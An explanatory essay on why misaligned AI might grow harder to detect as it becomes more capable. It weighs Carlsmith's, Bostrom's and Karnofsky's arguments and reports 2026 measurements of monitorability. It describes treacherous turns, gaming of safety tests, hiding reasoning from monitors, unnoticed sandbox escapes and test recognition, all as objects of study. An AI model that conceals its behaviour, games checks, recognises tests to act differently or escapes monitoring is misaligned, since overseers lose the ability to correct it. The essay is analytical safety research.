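# Why uncontrollable AI could become harder to detect as intelligence grows, and how small drives to expand could become decisive

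## The argument and its terms

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. One argument in the field concerns AI systems that grow beyond human control without anyone noticing in time. It claims first that the more capable an AI system is, the less its problematic behaviour shows. It also claims that even a slight tendency to take more resources, copies or influence could end human control once the system is highly capable. The two claims are alarming mainly in combination, since a hidden fault that never grows does little harm and people usually repair a growing fault that they can see.

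Most of the systems in question are language models, or agents built on them. A language model is a program that produces text, a skill it gets from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this training works. The model is a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes mistakes on the training examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding answers and actions that people or automatic graders rate highly. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, read the results and take the next step with little human supervision. Training of this kind rewards good results on the cases that came up, but it doesn't show developers which tendencies the model acquired,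 so a system can have a tendency that nobody intended.

### Five premises and an example

Written out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Some AI systems will have a tendency, perhaps a slight one, to expand beyond what people authorised.
2. As systems become more capable, the signs of this tendency fade faster than methods of detection improve.
3. The tendency therefore goes uncorrected.
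4. Given enough capability and time, even a slight tendency has large effects.
5. These effects become irreversible before people act.

If all five hold, people lose control.

Suppose an agent runs a company's computers, assigning jobs to servers, starting new servers when demand rises and shutting them down when it falls. The work and the company's approved reserve together require 1,000 servers, but the agent keeps 1,020 without being asked to. The extra 20 look like ordinary prudence and raise the bill only slightly.

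Premise 2 compares how fast detection improves with how fast the signs fade. It could be true even if detection improved every year, provided that the signs faded faster. Premise 3 is stated separately because whether the company corrects a fault does not depend only on whether it notices the fault. The company might reset every allocation each quarter and so correct a fault that it never noticed. Or it might see the twenty servers and leave them alone because an inquiry would cost more than the servers do.

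Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a related argument in six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first is that it will become feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand what power would do for their plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will scale up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and the sixth is that this outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, conditional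 on the earlier ones, and arrived at about 5 per cent for all six, later raising the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The same calculation applies to the five premises above. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the conclusion has only about a 33 per cent chance. Carlsmith's argument differs in having no separate premise about fading signs, though its phrase about systems that look attractive to deploy partly covers this. The power-seeking in that argument is also large by the time it matters, whereas here the tendency may start out slight, so the argument here depends heavily on premise 4. Finally, the five premises lead only to loss of control. Whether that would also be a catastrophe is a further question, which Carlsmith rightly treats as a separate premise.

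### Capability, misalignment and oversight

Capability means how well a system achieves results across many tasks. This is "intelligence" in the practical sense, and it implies nothing about consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", since the same system can do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A general score is therefore a poor guide for this argument, which depends on the particular skills that make expansion possible or hard to see. A system could be strong in those skills and weak elsewhere.

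A system is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from lack of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They point out that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but that people may also keep control of a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures. The server agent is misaligned in a small way, but it is under control as long as an administrator can take the twenty servers back.

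Those safety measures depend on oversight, which covers testing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Without the information these provide, an off switch is of little use because people would not know when to press it.

### Uncontrollable systems

An AI system is uncontrollable if it can get round or counter nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or restrict its influence on the world. Some writing on AI risk describes the conflict between such a system and people as a "game of dominance". The system plans to bring about some state of the world, and people who do not want that state try to change the plan or stop the system, for instance by switching it off. The system wins if it brings about that state anyway.

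Under this definition, the system needs enough skill to beat the people it actually faces in the situation at hand, but it doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. A system that is very bad at moving physical objects might still win by breaking through computer security or persuading the right employee. The system also needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power. Strategic awareness only requires correct prediction, so a system could have it without feelings or a sense of self.

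It follows that a system is uncontrollable relative to a particular person or group. A large security team might easily stop an agent that a firm with one overworked administrator could not. It also follows that a system can be uncontrollable before anyone has tried to control it, in which case people will find out only when they try. Conversely, a system that nobody has corrected may still be correctable. Premise 3 establishes only that the system has not been corrected, so the argument also needs premises 4 and 5.

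### Loss of control

"Uncontrollable" describes a system, while "loss of control" describes what has happened to the people around it and has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared two definitions that came out of broad expert consultation. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In one case that Stix and colleagues cite, a coding system wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as a loss of control under the EU definition, but it does not under the Safety Report's, because people could easily take charge again.

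Stix and colleagues sort cases of loss of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) into three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is very damaging but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

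In the five-premise argument, loss of control is the point after which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or a population of them. The loss must last, but it can be of any severity. This is close to the definition in the 2026 Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes as covering scenarios where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The phrase "extremely costly" sets no sharp boundary, and probably no definition can, because regaining control may become harder for a long time before it becomes prohibitively difficult. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly notes that loss of control can build up through drift and dependency and need not be a single event.

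According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Uuk and colleagues repeat the Safety Report's related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to supervise. The server agent could cause a mixture of the two, accumulating machines while the company forgets how to run them without it.

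The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring any of this about. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The main weakness was that none of the studies showed convincingly that its findings carry over from the laboratory to real use. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so little can be concluded from either assessment about the systems of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues also assessed the properties one at a time, whereas the five premises concern what happens when several combine.

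### Where the argument comes from

The idea that machines could escape human control is older than any of the premises now used to argue for it. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of a timeline of such ideas. The timeline also includes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1959 description of how a good enough machine could design a better one. Good developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), adding that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Machines improving machines is one way a small beginning could have large effects.

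The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, supplied much of the reasoning about why correction might come too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that people rely on feedback to control what they do, so the power to stop a machine is useless without information about when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their muscles. Operators are in the same condition when a machine works faster than they can follow. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The harm comes from too much of something useful in moderation, without malice or a breakdown.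 Wiener also doubted that more intelligence would make machines more obedient, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

Premise 1 draws mostly on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, including one towards acquiring resources. He defined these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Later writers developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for many different final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the idea that signs of uncontrollable AI could fade as intelligence grows. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argues that greater intelligence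 makes AI systems visibly safer up to some point and more dangerous beyond it. He calls this reversal the treacherous turn.

The emphasis on small misalignments came later. In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio responded to the hope that future systems will be aligned well enough by warning that the difference in power between AI and humans may amplify a slight misalignment. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he compares AI systems to corporations, whose legal goal of profit only roughly matches what society wants from them. The more powerful a corporation is, the more likely it is to find loopholes where profit and society's interests diverge. The analogy makes amplification believable, but it also suggests that amplification can be contained, since societies have passed antitrust and environmental laws and have often enforced them in time.

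### Neighbouring warnings

The argument concerns only cases in which developers produce a destructive AI without meaning to. Everyone at the company with the server agent, for example, may be competent and well-meaning. Much public concern is instead about people who use AI to do harm, such as criminals who have it write malicious code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate kinds of risk and places loss of control among the malfunctions. Bengio likewise separates people who deliberately build a destructive AI from developers who produce one unwittingly.

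Most malfunctions also fall outside the argument, because they are easy to notice. If the agent crashed the payroll system, somebody would repair it the same day. Such failures can still do harm, and Stix and colleagues hold that a malfunction could trigger loss of control even without any misalignment. But an ordinary failure does not resist repair. Carlsmith draws the contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A system that pursues power would work against the people cleaning up.

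The five premises allow for the scenario of popular fiction, in which a machine turns openly hostile and seizes power in a day, but they do not require it. Bostrom's treacherous turn does end in a sudden strike. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* states that loss of control would most likely emerge gradually, and premises 4 and 5 require only gradual growth.

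### What would keep the example harmless

The server agent stays harmless if any one of the premises fails. The company might gladly approve a reserve of twenty more servers if asked, in which case the expansion was not unauthorised. An auditor might compare the servers in use with the servers on the bill every month, which would reveal the gap however skilful the agent is, unless the agent also keeps the records. The company might routinely cap or reset the allocation. Even a very large surplus would be reversible if staff could cut the power and run the business by other means.

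As the example stands, however, premise 4 fails. An agent that holds 1,020 servers this year and 1,020 in ten years has wasted some electricity, and it does not matter whether anyone finds out. The case changes if the two per cent is a rate of growth rather than a fixed margin. Holdings that grow by two per cent a month double in about three years, while the work stays the same. The case also changes if the agent uses the spare servers, for example to run more copies of itself. A defender of the argument has to explain why a slight tendency would take one of these forms, and why nobody would have stepped in by then.

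## Why a more capable AI could be harder to catch

Behaviour is conspicuous to the extent that observers are likely to notice it and recognise it as a problem. This depends on the act, the observer and any effort at concealment. Twenty spare servers among a thousand would be harder to notice in the company's bill than five hundred. An auditor who knows how much computing the work requires might spot even the twenty, but one who only checks that the invoices add up would miss them. If the agent misdescribed the spare machines in its reports, they would be harder for either auditor to detect.

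Greater capability can affect all of this, sometimes by making an AI easier to catch. A more capable agent might do bigger and more visible things, and the company might give its auditors more capable tools. A defender of premise 2 therefore has to explain why the signs would fade on balance. They could fade through at least five mechanisms, which people often conflate, although only some involve deceit.

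### Five ways for the signs to fade

The simplest reason is that better systems make fewer clumsy errors. Suppose an early version of the server agent sometimes misjudges demand and crashes the payroll system. After each crash, an engineer reads the logs and may notice twenty idle servers. A better version causes no crashes, so no engineer comes to investigate, and the same twenty servers go unnoticed even though the agent has hidden nothing. Bostrom imagines this happening across a whole society. Driverless vehicles and military drones have fewer accidents as they improve, and the public concludes, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." The public is right about accidents but wrong to extend the conclusion to faults that don't come from incompetence.

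A capable system may also anticipate what people will correct. As misaligned systems get better at predicting the results of their actions, Carlsmith expects them, other things equal, to do less of what would lead people to detect and correct them. If an agent had learned that the finance department queries any overspend above three per cent, it might keep its overspend to two. It would need foresight and an objective that correction would hinder, but it wouldn't need to lie. Carlsmith adds that a system's awareness that power is useful may be closely akin to its awareness that getting caught would hinder its goals. If so, the period in which systems misbehave openly could be very short, or there might not be one.

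In the main version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI goes further and behaves well as a strategy. While it is weak, it cooperates and passes its tests in a closed environment to win its release. It acts on its own goals only once it is too strong to stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that the AI could also turn when people stop monitoring it. A server agent following this strategy would keep exactly the 1,000 servers it was allowed for as long as the administrators could overrule it. Even a perfect audit during that time would find no extra servers, because there would be none. The agent would be hiding its disposition to acquire more, which is much harder to detect than extra servers.

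This version requires an intention to deceive, but Bostrom describes another that does not. In it, an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can do so only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that Bostrom's definition covers such cases, since it does not require the early good behaviour to be part of a plan. Someone who tested the early system for deceit would correctly find none.

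The fourth mechanism is that overseers may no longer be able to check the work. Suppose the agent forecasts demand from thousands of signals and concludes that the company needs twenty more servers in reserve. The administrators can see the machines and read the explanation, but they can't tell whether it is correct. Carlsmith expects very capable planners to consider options people would never think of, and to understand physical and social dynamics that people don't. An honest agent with a mistaken idea of prudence would be just as hard to check as a dishonest one. Dishonesty would become easier, though, because overseers who can't follow the work have to rely on what the system tells them. Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2023 that systems much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him telling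 a conference, "You won't realize what's going on."

Finally, correcting a fault can make it harder to detect, because developers can penalise only the cases they find. In Carlsmith's example, a penalty for lying may teach a system to avoid lies that people would detect. Similarly, if the company penalised the server agent whenever an audit found a surplus, the training would favour anything that produced clean audits, whether the agent returned the servers or kept them somewhere the auditors never look.

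Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a scenario around this mechanism in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. In it, AI systems steal money, their developers train them not to, and the incidents become rare. One character charts the decline and predicts that a big enough model will have no incidents. Another replies that the systems may only have become more patient and better at not getting caught. Incidents would decline in either case, so the characters can't tell from the chart who is right.

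Correction can have this effect even on things that don't know what a test is. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication in the test environment, so they survived the test and then replicated quickly outside it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some of them still passed. *AI Deception* (2023) lists the case as cheating on a safety test, though the organisms had no goals and no model of Ofria. They evolved this way because his program deleted only the fast replicators that the test identified, and the rest were able to multiply.

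The right remedy depends on the mechanism. Only the planned form of the treacherous turn strictly requires an intention to deceive, so even a perfect lie detector would not help with an agent that sincerely overestimates the reserve it needs, or with one that has stopped causing the crashes that used to bring in an engineer.

### Karnofsky's analogies

In his 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky wishes that AI safety were like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real one and the usual worst case is a handful of accidents and a recall. He then gives four reasons why a good test result for an AI can mislead, each with an analogy.

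When a change in training is followed by fewer incidents of deception, the AI system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught. Karnofsky illustrates this problem with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals were disqualified for doping. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career. The analogy fits a system that knows it has something to hide, but not an honest system whose work nobody can check. It also offers some hope, because Armstrong was eventually exposed, largely through the testimony of former teammates. An investigator of AI systems would need some equivalent, such as another system that reports what it has seen.

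People can't observe how someone will use power before handing it over. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the king's two elder daughters flatter him while he is dividing his kingdom and show their contempt once they rule it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story and compares the daughters to a misaligned AI, which would defeat its own purposes by revealing its goals while people could still modify it or shut it down. Karnofsky compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars reduced their emissions during laboratory tests and released up to forty times more nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators uncovered this partly by testing the cars on the road. A comparable test of an AI would mean giving it a real opportunity to disempower humanity, which nobody can responsibly do.

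That is a good reason to worry about a sudden seizure of power, but it applies less well to a slight drive to expand. A company can test for such a drive by counting the servers its server agent uses in ordinary operation. Lear gave his kingdom away all at once, after a test that rewarded speeches, but the company could hand over a hundred servers, watch for a year and then hand over more. This would catch an agent that takes a little whenever it can, though not one waiting for a much larger opportunity.

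Another of Karnofsky's analogies compared safety research in 2022 to studying human medicine on laboratory mice, because the systems of the day could hardly deceive their supervisors even if researchers wanted them to. He expected this problem to be temporary, and it has largely passed, since researchers can now study deception and recognition of tests in current models. His remaining analogy, which he admits "barely feels like an analogy", is first contact with extraterrestrials, since nobody has any experience of minds far more capable than humans. It gives people reason to be unsure whether their methods would keep working, but no particular reason to expect the signs of misbehaviour to fade.

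He closes with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without references or a trusted adviser. Some applicants want to help, some want to please and some want to steal. The analogy fits the problem of unverifiable work well, because the child would struggle to judge even a truthful answer. However, the child can only interview the applicants, while developers can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of the situation and compare what it does. They can also look at its internal workings.

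*Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of the essay by Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a problem missing from the essay's list. If deceiving the operators would serve one of an AI's objectives, Soares argues, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding useful facts will tend to find it. He compares preventing this to keeping an AI from learning that the Earth is round. Flat-earth literature is enough to mislead a dull system, but a capable one will work out the truth from shadows in two cities, and developers cannot remove its trigonometry without ruining it. Such an AI behaves well until it discovers that deception would be useful, unlike Lear's daughters, who were lying in wait all along. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares concludes that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts" that training could remove.

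The argument's weak point is the step from knowing about an advantage to using it. Most people know of frauds they could get away with but do not commit them. Soares replies that a trained reluctance may not apply when a system sees the same act in a new, more abstract way, just as someone who could never kill by hand might still drop a bomb. He admits that he offers little defence of the claim that keeping a system from using advantages is as hard as keeping it from noticing truths.

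### Would weaker systems give people warning?

The most common objection to premise 2 is that AI systems will misbehave clumsily before they can do it well, and people will learn from those failures. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that fail this way and have time to work on solutions. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can correct them. He calls such incidents warning shots and thinks they would be important evidence about the training methods that produced them.

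The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is even more optimistic. Reviewing Bostrom's book in 2015, he granted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think one especially likely. He has also argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to have human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become hard to maintain. Others turned this into a rival prediction, called the sordid stumble, that an AI with bad values will give itself away before it learns to lie convincingly. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this prediction with Bostrom's.

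Goertzel suggested that researchers look for treacherous turns in weaker systems. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, describes one attempt. A team trained simple agents by trial and error in environments that contained an observer and rewarded a treacherous turn. None of the agents developed one, although the team could easily plant such behaviour by tampering with the training data or having an agent imitate examples. This suggests that an incentive is not always enough to produce a turn, but it is weak evidence about far more capable systems, because agents this simple may have been unable to represent the observer's power over them.

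Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and a correction may treat only the symptom. Warnings may also become rarer as systems grow more capable, even if nobody has solved the underlying problem, and people could then conclude that the earlier trouble was only a lack of intelligence. Some developers might also continue despite the warnings, for profit or to keep ahead of a competitor. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus by the 1980s.

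Soares adds that an AI can improve gradually without producing a series of half-formed deceptions for people to catch. In the round Earth example, the system slowly gets better at trigonometry, geography and reasoning about shadows. None of these skills looks like a belief that the Earth is round, but once the system has all of them, it can discover that fact suddenly.

These replies weaken the objection without defeating it, because people keep what they learned from the warnings even if the warnings later stop. Much depends on how long systems can see that hiding would benefit them but cannot yet do it well, and on how people use that time. If this period lasts for years and developers trace the incidents to their cause, later systems may have no such tendency to hide. If developers have only months and just penalise each incident, they may make the tendency harder to see. Carlsmith compares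 the early incidents to children's lies, which adults spot easily, but spotting them is poor preparation for catching an adult much cleverer than oneself. And if the signs fade without any lying, as when an agent stops crashing things, there may be no mistake to catch.

### Better overseers and better-behaved systems

Carlsmith also says that the ability to detect bad behaviour can grow along with the ability to avoid detection, and that some AI systems could help people catch others. Karnofsky lists two promising lines of work. One is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might reveal deception that its behaviour does not. He thinks it would be considerably harder for a system to arrange misleading internal workings than to behave misleadingly. The other is supervision by AI systems with more resources than the one they supervise, combined with extra-thorough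 audits at random. For the server agent, a second AI could recalculate the company's needs from scratch. Such supervision would help most with work that people can no longer check themselves.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, Carlsmith points out that developers don't need interpretability to train larger models or, probably, to sell them, so interpretability can fall behind while the business does well. Second, the AI helpers may fail in the same way as the system they watch. A second agent with the same training might agree with the first about how large a reserve is prudent, and Karnofsky worries that very advanced systems might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless.

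Logic alone can't settle whether AI's ability to evade oversight will improve faster than people's ability to catch it. In April 2026, Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview said that the model was better at working around restrictions than earlier ones, and that the company's monitoring had also improved. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, examines the question using interviews with 25 experts. Measurements on recent models now provide evidence as well.

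Another objection is that more capable systems may have less to hide. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, considers a model that cooperates during training so that it can pursue another goal later. Such a model needs long-term goals, an understanding that it is in training, and a conception of what its developers want, separate from its own goal. Wheaton argues that these are unlikely to arise in an order that leads to deception, because a language model learns a great deal about instructions and ethics from text before developers train it to pursue goals. The easiest way for that training to change the model is to direct it toward the goal it already understands. A model that believes its goal is the one its developers intended, even mistakenly, has no reason to fake cooperation.

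Wheaton also responds to the example of Ofria's organisms. The simulation rewarded slow replication inside the test and fast replication outside it, so evolution pushed in opposite directions. In ordinary AI development, the model either stops changing after its release or is trained further in the same direction as before.

The argument makes deliberate deception of this kind less likely, but it doesn't cover other routes to concealment. Wheaton explicitly excludes models that learn to seek reward by exploiting flaws in how people grade them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar case, in which a simulated robot arm trained to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have succeeded. The argument also doesn't rule out an agent that sincerely believes the company would want a larger reserve. The estimate depends, too,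 on developers training models for short-term goals first and very long-term goals only later.

A system can also be better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model yet and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's explanation, which compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would by leading them up harder climbs. If a model has fewer faults to find but each can do more harm, missing one becomes more serious.

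### How fast concealment has to grow

A rough model makes the comparison in premise 2 more precise. Let p be the chance that someone catches the tendency in a given year. Better detection raises p, and all five mechanisms lower it, including those that involve no deceit. The model groups the mechanisms' effects together as "concealment" and assumes that p is proportional to the ratio of detection to concealment. Premise 2 holds if concealment improves by a larger factor each year than detection does. If detection becomes twice as effective every year and concealment three times as effective, p falls by a third every year.

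Suppose p, the chance of catching the tendency in a given year, starts at 30 per cent. If detection keeps pace with concealment, p stays there, and the chance that the tendency goes unnoticed for ten years is less than 3 per cent. If p instead falls by a third each year, the chance that nobody ever catches it is about 37 per cent, and about four-fifths of the total chance of discovery comes in the first three years. This supports taking early warnings seriously, since looking harder later would make up for little of what people missed early on.

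Whether a particular tendency is caught depends on how well the AI conceals it and how well the people monitoring that AI can detect it. Excellent tools in a research laboratory don't help a company that hasn't installed them. A high average detection rate isn't reassuring either if the systems that escape detection are the ones with the most resources.

Growth makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. If the server agent's holdings double in three years, its surplus grows from 20 machines to about 1,000, and a surplus fifty times as large is much easier to notice. Concealment would have to improve fast enough to outpace both better detection and the growth of the surplus. Having fewer crashes would hardly be enough. An agent whose forecasts nobody can check might manage it, because people could see the thousand machines and believe that the company needed them. An agent might also succeed by delaying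 its expansion until it no longer mattered who noticed.

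## Measurements of how well recent models can be watched

If premise 2 is true, people should catch a shrinking share of what AI models do wrong as the models improve. Nobody can measure that share directly, because doing so would take a complete list of the wrongs, including those nobody noticed. Researchers instead measure related things. Some test whether a model is able to hide its behaviour when told to, and others test whether it tends to hide anything without being asked. Very few look for harm that has already happened and gone undetected. Many of the alarming figures from 2026 concern the ability to hide behaviour, which is not evidence that a model has done so unasked.

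### What UK AISI expected in May and found in December

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. For its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI's summary of the report, existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, though Taylor's personal verdict was "Not great, not terrible."

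They worried that the techniques work because today's models happen to have several convenient properties, each of which developers could lose without meaning to. The most useful is that models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. This written reasoning, called chain of thought, would disappear if developers moved to designs that reason entirely in internal numerical states. Models also keep their memories and communicate with other models in text. Future ones might store memories as lists of numbers, or go on changing their weights between sessions. People could still watch what a model does, but Taylor and colleagues regard this as a minimum that works only where a harmful act is plainly incriminating. Keeping twenty spare servers, unlike wiping a database, is not plainly incriminating.

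They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could erode and rated the likelihood of each in the period before AI fully automates AI research. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance. The ratings are informed judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, such as whether designs with unreadable reasoning will take over and whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. UK AISI's summary adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some oversight could vanish without anyone noticing, which bears on premise 3.

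The institute therefore began to track these properties in its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Monitorability is the degree to which people can catch a system's misbehaviour from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

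One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems of about six minutes at most, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about forty minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning can catch only the thinking that a model has to write down, so a model that can work out more silently could form longer plans without the monitor seeing them. Mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for planning, because a competition problem is clearly stated and ends with an answer. An agent hiding surplus servers from auditors for years would also have to remember its plan, and current agents keep their memories in text, which a monitor could read.

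The researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

Another experiment used a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach and do. The researchers had models try to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. The rate was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for the newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT. The monitor caught nearly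 all the escapes that required the most complicated operations.

The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The higher figure matters more for judging the risk from a future model inclined to escape, since such a model would not refuse. It measures Mythos 5.2's ability to escape, and the refusals are evidence that its tendency to do so is much weaker.

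### How often models recognise a test

Tests before release can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, as the cars in the Volkswagen scandal did. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model may be able to tell tests from real use without being inclined to do so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both this ability and this inclination in four models. They put the models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

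The highest figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that in one set of tests, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or what it did as a result.

Anthropic's measure is narrower. In its automated audits, one AI model typically plays a difficult user and the model being audited responds. An investigator with tools for reading that model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent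 for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are compatible because a model may wonder whether it is being tested in nearly every case but act on that thought in fewer than half. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that thinks it is being tested might become more careful, or it might take risks because it believes nothing is real.

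Comparisons with older models also need care. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Because that figure counts private consideration, the step from 29 to 43 per cent isn't a measured increase in one quantity. The same notes describe a rise of about 30 per cent in comments about testing between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals, and to a change in how the model phrased them, than to any large change in its reasoning about tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and that the model did not always put it into words, so counting only its comments would have missed some of it.

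OpenAI also said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using other AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

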